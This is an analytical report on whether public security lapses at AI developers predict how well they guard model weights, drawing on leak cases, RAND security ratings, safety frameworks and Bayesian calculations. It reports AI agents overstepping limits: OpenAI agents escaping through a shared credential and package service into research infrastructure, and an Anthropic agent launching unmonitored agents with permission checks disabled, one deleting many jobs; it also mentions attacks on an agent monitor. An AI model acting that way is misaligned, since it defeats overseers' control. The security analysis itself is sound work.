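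If AI developers are like BP, a careless product team is mainly evidence about that team, and weaker evidence about the executives who also oversee the research infrastructure. But a developer's teams may differ less from each other than BP's refineries did. BP had acquired some of its refineries from other companies, along with their existing systems, while a developer's product and research teams may share code, tools and offices.

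Security faults are also more worrying than workplace injuries because a leaked password can bring a thief closer to the weights, while a worker slipping on the stairs doesn't bring a refinery any closer to an explosion. Refineries also don't usually face an opponent who searches for the weakest part of the plant. BP's experience is therefore most relevant to lapses that don't bring an attacker closer to the weights, since culture is the only possible link between those lapses and how well the weights are protected.

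### What people in the industry have reported

Employees can observe a company's habits directly, so their accounts could answer questions that lapses leave open. Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the few employees to have given a warning under their own name. He warned that foreign intelligence services might get into OpenAI's systems. This is more relevant to weights than a fault in an app, because it concerned the company's systems in general and he had worked with them. But it is one person's judgement from several years ago, and OpenAI may have changed a lot since then. Aschenbrenner might have a grievance because OpenAI dismissed him, but he gave the warning before that.

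Thiergart's more specific remark that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops suggests that in May 2025 some developers had not yet adopted all the basic practices needed for SL2. But the remark was about developers in general, so it gives no reason to rank one company below another.

Companies' own explanations are usually less informative. Anthropic attributed both of its lapses in March 2026 to human error. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody caught the errors before they became public. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel similarly criticised BP for lacking effective methods to find the underlying causes of its accidents and near misses, which meant that its repairs could fix the immediate fault without removing the cause.

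A developer could give outsiders much better evidence by publishing the underlying causes of a lapse and stating whether the same staff, tools or checks also protect its research infrastructure. OpenAI's account of its escaped agents in August 2026 came closer to this than most. OpenAI disclosed that the shared credential was a deliberate design choice, and that staff who looked into an alarm in June had advised against stopping the test. Those decisions concerned the research infrastructure itself, so they are far more direct evidence of how OpenAI protects its weights than the plain-text chats in its Mac app.

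## How have weights been leaked or stolen so far?

Developers or their customers have lost weights in at least four known cases since 2022. Nobody has shown that a scan of the developer's public systems would have given warning in any of them. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's "Miqu" leaked through people outside the company who already had the files. Intruders reached weights at NovelAI, an image and story generator, and at the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, but neither company has explained how the intruders first got in. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's most capable private model, though such a theft could easily stay secret.

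### Recipients who passed the files on

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta sent complete copies to those it approved. A week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them for this to contain the leak. Meta has never named the source, who was very probably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

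None of Meta's security controls had to fail for this to happen. Two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data stop people from copying weights without permission, but Meta had given the recipients permission. Once the files were on outsiders' computers, they would stay secret only if no recipient passed them on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sends a model to 500 people and each has a 1 in 200 chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one does is about 92%. This is why a leak was likely even if Meta chose its recipients well. An outsider could have predicted it from Meta's announcement, which described the access programme, but scanning Meta's websites would not have helped.

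Miqu leaked in a similar way. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model of that name to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2, and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak.

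The Miqu file came from another organisation's premises. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) warn in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* that copies held in such places need protection. A developer that gives its weights to customers relies on their security and staff as well as its own, and the developer's apps and databases provide no evidence about the customers' security or staff.

### The intrusion at NovelAI

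NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a breach three days later. Its developer, Anlatan, said someone had got into its GitHub account and other code repositories. The stolen files included the image model and source code, and people soon shared them online.

Anlatan was still trying to remove copies almost eight weeks later. In a takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan (2022) complained about a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained code from the company's back-end system. It also listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users, and said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. A company cannot disable weights that strangers have downloaded the way it can cancel a leaked password.

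Of the four cases, this one fits the popular inference best. An outsider entered systems that hold code, where lapses are common, and took weights. Anlatan did not say how the intruder got in. An employee may have published a key by mistake, in which case a search like the one Wiz ran on GitHub might have found it beforehand. But a stolen password or a deceptive email would explain the intrusion equally well.

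NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, was also a small company, and it had apparently kept its model where someone who broke into its code repositories could reach it. At a developer that keeps its weights in a separate environment, the same intrusion would have exposed only code. The loss was also smaller because Anlatan had adapted its image model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could already download.

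### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, who can also train their own versions on its machines. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder read the settings of customers' model evaluation jobs. Those settings contained keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

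The next breach came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines and had a security incident on 23 October. A day later, the intruder used that company to reach the machines and ran a program on them that exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

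#### Did the intruders reach weights?

Fireworks acknowledged in a notice on 9 November that, for a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal. David and a Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), both describe the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. Claims Journal links them to the investigation of the 6 October breach. If that link is right, the intruder reached the weights with Fireworks' own credentials, before anyone broke in through the cloud company.

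It is unclear what "incomplete" means here. A checkpoint from an unfinished training run may work almost as well as the final model, while a fragment of a weight file is close to useless by itself. The weights belonged to customers, and many were probably adapted from models that anyone can download, since Fireworks specialises in open models. The case shows that outside criminals can reach weights at a large AI company, but it shows much less about how a leading developer protects its best model.

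The intruders seem to have been looking for credentials rather than weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that makes money by selling stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking. The thieves use a company's credentials to run models at its expense, and Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. The intruders reached weights because the credentials they had stolen also gave access to the accounts where Fireworks customers kept them.

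The stolen keys may also have led to incidents at other companies. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records still contained credentials. According to David, an attacker used them to plant a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about 11 hours on 29 October. Uber and Notion also traced incidents to Fireworks, though David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

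#### What Fireworks said at first

Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, then admitted about a month later that some had been affected. Notion, a customer, had a similar experience. According to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told the company on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Six days later Fireworks confirmed a final list of affected data, and Notion found users' chat transcripts in it.

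There is no sign that Fireworks was hiding anything. Investigators need time to reconstruct what an intruder did, so early statements cover only what they have found so far. But companies often say within a day or two of a lapse that it did not affect their models, as Anthropic did about its open file store. Fireworks' experience is a reason to treat such statements as provisional, particularly when an intruder has used valid credentials.

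Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder obtained its internal credentials, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a visible lapse was to blame. The route through the cloud company is clearer, because the fault that let the intruder in was a supplier's and a scan of Fireworks' own websites and apps would have missed it. 杨 reports that Fireworks has since cancelled affected credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. The move suggests that those jobs had not been separate enough from the rest of its systems.

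### Thefts of designs and code

Other well-documented thefts from AI developers involved code and designs more than weights. In the clearest case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account from 2022 to 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. Ding pasted the text into a notes program on a work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped Ding avoid detection. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

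The stolen documents described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into one machine for training models. They would help someone build a training cluster, but they did not contain a trained model. Ding pasted text into a notes program, a method that would not work for a terabyte of weights. Still, an employee with legitimate access took some of Google's most valuable secrets for months, and security flaws in Google's products would not have revealed the theft.

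xAI has made similar accusations, but in civil lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, whom it accused of copying confidential files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI itself a month later. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended version. That ruling did not decide whether the engineer had taken the files. xAI's complaints, too, were mainly about source code and technical know-how.

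In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. It said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD's entry does not list weights among the stolen material, but it is an AI-generated summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the thieves got none.

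Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It copies some of the model's abilities, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, so it is not weight theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. This shows how well developers detect abusive customers rather than how well they guard weight files.

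### Would a scan have given warning?

The table sorts the cases by cause. Its last column considers only what someone could have found by examining the developer's public systems beforehand.

| Cause | Case | What got out | Would a scan have given warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised recipient | LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of four models | No |
| Authorised recipient | Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | No |
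| External intrusion | NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Unknown; Anlatan did not explain how the intruder got in |
| External intrusion | Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Customers' keys, datasets and incomplete weights | Unknown; Fireworks has not said how it lost the credentials |
| Supplier | Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | More customer data | No, unless it covered the cloud company |
| Supplier (probably) | Mistral, 2026 | 450 repositories of code and training data | Probably not |
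| Insider | Google, 2022 to 2023 | Designs for chips and training systems | No |
| Insider (alleged) | xAI, 2025 | Confidential files about Grok | No |

Weights got out in four of these cases. A scan for visible faults would not have helped with LLaMA or Miqu, and it is unknown whether one would have helped at NovelAI or in the 6 October breach at Fireworks. Such faults might therefore have given warning of at most two of the four known losses, and possibly none. The two unexplained cases are the external intrusions, where a lapse would be most likely to matter. Hacktron's route through OpenAI's help forum shows that a fault in a public system can start such an intrusion, so the unexplained cases should not count as evidence against the popular inference that lapses in public systems indicate poor protection of weights.

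Comparing the companies doesn't support the inference either. The best-known lapses happened at DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, none of which is known to have lost private weights. The known weight losses happened to Meta, Mistral, Anlatan and customers of Fireworks. With so few companies, the lack of overlap could easily be due to chance. Researchers and journalists also pay more attention to famous developers' apps, so Anlatan or Fireworks may have had similar lapses that nobody looked for.

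How these companies shared and stored weights is more informative than lapses in their apps. Meta and Mistral gave copies to outsiders, and Fireworks stored its customers' weights where someone with stolen internal credentials could access them. Outside observers can learn about some of these arrangements from access programmes, contracts and lists of suppliers. That information would have been far more useful for predicting a leak like LLaMA's than a report about an unencrypted app.

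### Small models and undetected thefts

The older cases may be a poor guide to how someone would steal a leading model today. Meta gave LLaMA to any researcher it approved, and released the model's successor to the public five months after announcing LLaMA. NovelAI and Mistral had both built on models that other developers had published. A developer with a private model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train has more reason to guard its files than any of these companies had. LLaMA and Miqu also leaked from copies that had been sent out. If a developer never sends out copies, more of its remaining risk would come from insiders, suppliers and intruders.

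The known cases are also a skewed sample. People learned of the LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks because someone shared the files openly. The Fireworks weights incident came to light during an investigation of stolen credentials and customer data, which the company had to discuss with its customers anyway. If a thief copied only weights and kept them private, the public might not find out.

States have good reasons to keep stolen weights private. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post, Banerjee argues that a country like Russia would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing power and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows for an exception if the model was unusually good value and still unreleased. Otherwise, a state would gain more by using the model quietly for its own hacking or research. Announcing the theft would also prompt the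 developer to fix whatever security gap the thieves had used.

A developer that discovered the theft of its weights might not make it public, just as OpenAI did not announce the 2023 intrusion into its messaging systems.

The lack of any confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose that each successful theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. There would be a 59% chance that five thefts all stayed secret, and a 35% chance that ten did. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, which probably depends on how closely the developer watches its own systems. A developer with poor monitoring could have no known thefts only because it failed to notice them.

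## What do direct assessments of weight security show?

Direct evidence about weight security is scarce, and only two developers have reported ratings. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, which means that skilled state hackers could probably steal their weights. These ratings can't show whether lapses distinguish weak developers from strong ones, because both companies have had well-known lapses and no developer without such lapses has a comparable rating.

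### The ratings reported in December 2026

The Financial Times published its report on 4 December. Georgakopoulos (2026) writes in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that the newspaper got the ratings from two people who knew the results of security assessments at both companies. According to Faisal, Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal mentions no comparable reply from OpenAI, and neither company immediately answered Reuters.

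If Anthropic is right about the access, the ratings are less direct than they seem. Outsiders can't see many of the controls that RAND expects at SL3, such as the limit on how many people can copy the weights. An assessor without internal access would have to rely on interviews, company documents and public incidents. Those incidents could include lapses, or the July 2026 break-in that began at OpenAI's help forum. To the extent that the assessors used those incidents, comparing the ratings with the lapses would be circular.

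Accounts of the ratings also differ slightly. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) places both companies at or slightly below the third level (SL3). The summary at the top of Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places both below SL3, but the body of the article places them "at or below" it. This matters because a company that fully meets SL3 should stop most criminal gangs and industrial spies, while one just short of it might not.

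Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has studied how both developers handle security, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her judgement is stronger evidence than an anonymous one, but the accounts of the article don't give her basis for it.

According to Mehta, Rosen wants the companies to improve protection by isolating their systems from external networks, tightening control over their suppliers and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

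These measures are very different from those that prevent a typical lapse. Cutting researchers off from the internet, unlike setting a password, makes their work harder every day. A company could therefore be careful about ordinary security and still fall short of SL4 because it was unwilling to make its researchers' work that much harder. Its rating would reflect that choice, which can't be inferred from its lapses.

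To prepare for state espionage, both companies have hired from American intelligence agencies, and OpenAI's hires include people from the CIA, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These recruits may know how foreign services operate, but hiring them shows effort and doesn't establish which attacks the companies can now stop.

### Anthropic's account of its own security

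Anthropic has published admissions that are fairly consistent with the rating it disputes. They appear in its August 2026 risk report, which the security blog ai.rud.is examined in detail in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer, including itself, could yet stop these attackers.

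The exclusion of insiders matters for the rating because the attackers in RAND's SL3 include employees with real access to a company's systems. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. If the August report uses the same definition, Anthropic does not claim to stop some of the attackers RAND includes in SL3. That would put Anthropic just below SL3, as Rosen said.

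A company has little reason to understate its own security, so these admissions are better evidence than the anonymous ratings. Anthropic's remark about other developers is weaker evidence, because the company cannot inspect their systems and its own shortcomings look more acceptable if others share them.

The risk report is less informative about how well the existing protections work. Anthropic lists ten controls, including the egress limits and two-party approval it announced in 2025 and a requirement that powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. It attached caveats to six of the ten, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify which six controls they apply to. Anthropic may have good reasons for redacting them, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but outsiders can't judge how serious the caveats are.

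Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Its models are improving faster than its defences, and more capable models are more attractive to steal. As it gets better at stopping people from misusing or distilling its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more appealing.

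#### Incidents inside the company

In one incident in the risk report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. None of these agents was under automated monitoring. One of them deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake, and staff learned about the agents only because of the deletion.

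This incident is much more relevant to weight security than Anthropic's open file store because it happened on the research infrastructure, though it is unclear whether the cluster held weights. Staff might not have noticed if an agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

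Another incident looks more like a typical lapse. A few contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of an API key through a weakness in a platform for collecting data. With it they could use models outside their assigned work, but they did not reach any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

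Anthropic responded far more quickly than xAI did to its published key. But outsiders had to point out the problem in both cases, so Anthropic's quick repair is not evidence that it would detect a thief on its own.

#### The security push of 2026

In early April 2026, days after its two public lapses in March, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

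Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. Retiring shared services fits a lesson from the OpenAI agents that escaped through a shared package service.

The improvements Anthropic had to make in 2026 included blocking outgoing traffic by default, so at least some of its clusters had presumably allowed more of it until then, even though the company had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic was making visible mistakes while judging that its deeper defences needed urgent work.

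That fits the popular inference, and this is one of the few cases where both kinds of evidence are available for the same company at the same time. However, Anthropic attributes the push to its growing use of AI agents, its rapid construction of new infrastructure, and a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and does not mention the lapses. Another developer in the same position might have needed the same work even if it had never exposed a file.

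### What other developers have claimed

The best direct evidence about OpenAI is its own account of the agents that penetrated its research infrastructure. The help forum break-in is less direct evidence because the researchers stopped at internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented it as showing how vulnerable leading AI companies are, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's observation that it was the latest in a series of breaches. But the researchers broke into only one company, and their success is weak evidence of whether the same approach would work at another.

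Most leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to handle dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes types of control, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but does not claim to meet a particular RAND security level.

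Google DeepMind has tied its framework most closely to RAND's scale. In February 2025 it recommended security levels based on what a model could do, from SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These levels were targets, so they are evidence of what the company thought it would need rather than what it had achieved.

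In its framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised protections against hacking and theft. For its most dangerous category of model, it promised them only to the extent that they were technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much security is worth paying for.

xAI made the boldest claim. In August 2025 it described its security standards as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, which would correspond roughly to SL3. The key it had published earlier that year doesn't contradict this, since nobody could have used it to copy weights, but xAI gave outsiders little with which to check the claim.

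Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and three revised versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A framework is most useful as evidence when it commits the company to something outsiders can later check, but they can rarely check whether a company has kept its promises about weight security.

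### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security. Developers may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so exaggerated claims carry some legal risk.

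SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. Weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would probably not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that the developer's weights are safe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that covers insiders, non-state attackers from outside the company and any other attackers they expect. They must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

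The code names attackers similar to those at RAND's SL3, but it doesn't require developers to reach a RAND level. The incident reports go to the AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them, so European regulators might know about a theft that the public has never heard of, if the developer noticed it.

### Outside assessors and scorecards

Independent assessors have recently gained better access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of their work concerns how models behave. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes.

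The section that METR reviewed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) touches on weight security. The report's contents list weight protection among the measures that could block a misaligned model. A barrier that stops a model from copying itself out of the company could also stop a human thief. But the METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not test the controls, so their review cannot confirm that the controls work.

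Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and agreed not to veto their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. The METR reviewers started before this arrangement and did not benefit from it. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. All four mainly study how models behave or work internally, so weight security is not their usual subject.

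Outside assessors could still learn something about weight security. In February and March 2026, before the new arrangement, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August, according to ai.rud.is. A three-week attempt to copy a file out of the research infrastructure would produce much better evidence about weight security than anyone has published so far.

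Public scorecards compare more companies, but they rely mainly on what those companies disclose. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, graded developers in six areas, none of which was weight security alone. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management based on their published frameworks, and treats security as one of several ways to reduce risk. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded leading developers until 2025, came closest to assessing weight security by grading how well they were preparing for the most demanding kinds of security.

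Scorecards have the opposite weakness to a judgement based on lapses, because a company can improve its grade by writing a better policy without changing anything on its servers. If the same company left a database open the next day, its policy score would stay the same. Scorecards can show which developers have thought seriously about weight security, but they are poor evidence of how hard the weights are to steal.

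### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

No published rating or detailed self-assessment shows how well DeepSeek protects its unreleased weights. The public evidence consists of its exposed database, its insecure iPhone app and the models it has released. Critics who infer poor weight security from the lapses, and people who reject that inference, have no more direct evidence to check their conclusions against.

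A developer that publishes its weights still has to protect its unreleased models, its training methods and its users' data. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, says it's quite possible that Chinese developers "have things privately that are really, really good". If so, DeepSeek and its rivals may have secrets worth stealing that outsiders don't know about.

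### Comparing developers

The table lists the lapses and intrusions described earlier next to the more direct evidence. "None prominent" means that the company is not involved in any of the best-known cases, though it may still have had lapses.

| Developer | Known lapses and intrusions | Direct evidence about weights | Quality of the direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Plain-text chats in its Mac app; unencrypted login tokens in Atlas; help forum login that led to internal code | Reported rating at or just below SL3; agents penetrated its research infrastructure | Rating from unnamed sources, with an unpublished method; detailed company account of the agents |
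| Anthropic | Open file store; leaked source code of Claude Code; contractors' API key | The same reported rating; admission that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers | The same weaknesses in the rating; credible admission, but with redacted details |
| Google DeepMind | None prominent | Target levels in its framework; an employee stole designs for chips and training systems | Targets don't show what it achieved; the theft is well documented but did not involve weights |
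| Meta | None prominent | LLaMA leaked after Meta sent the weights to researchers; general promises in its framework | The leak is well documented but says little about Meta's internal defences |
| xAI | Published key that worked for about two months | Claim that it can stop non-state thieves | Unverified |
| DeepSeek | Open database; insecure iPhone app | None public | None |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a reported rating, and it is the same for both, so the ratings can't show whether more lapses go with weaker weight security. There is no reported rating for developers such as Google DeepMind, which has no prominent lapse in the table. If Google DeepMind were rated SL4, that would fit the popular inference, while a rating of SL2 would count against it.

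The ratings are also coarse, so two developers with the same rating could differ a great deal in how hard their weights are to steal. Given the budgets that RAND assigns to attackers at SL2 and SL3, a company whose weights would cost $20,000 to steal and one whose weights would cost $900,000 to steal would both be between the two levels.

More ratings would help, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because there are so few developers to rate. Suppose an assessor measured all six developers in the table perfectly, and the true correlation between product security and weight security was 0.3, the illustrative figure used earlier. There would still be about a 26% chance that the measured correlation was negative, meaning that companies with worse product security would appear to guard their weights better. The assessor would need about 85 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation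 that weak by the usual statistical standard, and far fewer companies than that train the most capable models.

The comparison also penalises openness, because counting the known problems in each row could end up ranking the developers by how much they disclose. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's weaknesses comes from its own risk report, and OpenAI itself described how agents got through its defences. xAI and DeepSeek have published far less about theirs.

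## How much should one lapse change an estimate of weight security?

One lapse should usually change an estimate of weight security only slightly, especially if most developers have had a similar one. A fault that gave access to the weights themselves should change the estimate far more, because it can show that a developer had not reached the security level it claimed. Nobody has the data to measure either effect among AI developers, but calculations with assumed numbers can show how large each might reasonably be.

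### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, a 75% chance means 3 to 1, and a 95% chance means 19 to 1. Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move those odds. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, part of a guide to probability in forensic science, gives a version that needs only one multiplication:

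odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable a lapse is if a developer's weight protection is weak than if it is strong. If developers with weak protection have lapses twice as often as those with strong protection, the ratio is 2, and a lapse moves the odds that a developer's protection is weak from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If both groups have lapses equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

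Even if a weak developer is very likely to have a lapse, a developer that has had one may be about as likely to be strong as weak. This happens when strong developers have many lapses too. People easily confuse the chance that a weak developer has a lapse with the chance that a developer with a lapse is weak, a mistake lawyers know as the prosecutor's fallacy.

The rule leaves the starting odds to judgement. Two people who disagree about a developer's weight security before a lapse will probably still disagree afterwards, but if they accept the same ratio, they should both multiply their odds by it.

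### Four worked examples

In the first two examples, "weak" means that a developer has not reached SL2, the level that mostly requires good ordinary security. The starting estimate of an even chance and the lapse rates are assumptions.

Leaking a working key is a common lapse. Suppose 75% of weak developers and 55% of strong ones have done it. If half of all developers are weak, 65% have leaked a key, which matches the share Wiz found. The likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 55, or 1.36, so a leak raises the probability that a developer is weak only from 50% to 58%.

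Other leak rates for weak and strong developers would also average to 65%, but none would make a leak very informative. Even if every weak developer had leaked a key, 30% of the strong ones would have to have leaked one too. The ratio would then be 3.3, and a leak would raise an even starting estimate from 50% to 77%. No fault shared by 65% of developers can raise an even estimate further.

Now suppose a more serious lapse, such as a database that strangers can fully control, has happened at 15% of weak developers and 5% of strong ones. The ratio is 3, so the lapse raises a 50% chance that a developer is weak to 75%. Only the ratio matters, so rates of 60% and 20% would have the same effect. A rare lapse is more informative than a common one only if it is more concentrated among weak developers.

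The third example concerns a different claim, that a developer could not stop a leading state's hackers from stealing its weights. Someone might already be 95% sure of this for OpenAI or Anthropic, given their reported ratings and Anthropic's admissions. Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that SL3 is "well below what you need" against a country like China, as Mehta reports. If the graver lapse again has a ratio of 3, it triples the odds from 19:1 to 57:1, which raises the probability from 95% to about 98%.

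Even that small change may be too large. A developer can have excellent ordinary security and still be unable to stop a state, so the lapse probably distinguishes the two groups less well than it did for SL2. Anyone deciding whether to trust the developer with a dangerous model would be about as worried at 95% as at 98%.

The last example uses a breach-prediction tool instead of a lapse. At one setting, Liu and colleagues' classifier flagged 90% of the firms that later had a breach and 10% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose 1% of firms have a breach in the period the classifier covers. Among 10,000 firms, it would flag 90 of the 100 that have a breach and 990 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged firms, or about 8%, would have a breach.

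Axelsson (2000) illustrates the same problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy* with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If the disease affects roughly one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Axelsson was studying software that detects intruders, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits its effectiveness.

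The base rate in Liu and colleagues' data was lower than 1%, with fewer than 1,000 known victims and almost three million other organisations. At a rate of one victim in 3,000, a flagged organisation would have about a 0.3% chance of being a victim. Liu and colleagues note that a classifier could be more than 99% accurate on this population by never predicting a breach. The true rate is higher because many breaches go unreported, and leading AI developers probably face more attacks than an average organisation.

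The table applies the three ratios to several starting estimates.

| Estimate before the evidence | After a common leak (ratio 1.36) | After a graver lapse (ratio 3) | After a flag from the classifier (ratio 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 25% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

A lapse changes the estimate most when the observer was unsure beforehand. A lapse at DeepSeek should therefore change it more than one at OpenAI or Anthropic, because there is less direct evidence about DeepSeek's weight security.

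### Why some lapses come to light

The public learns of a lapse only if someone looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Each step introduces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the known cases are not a random sample.

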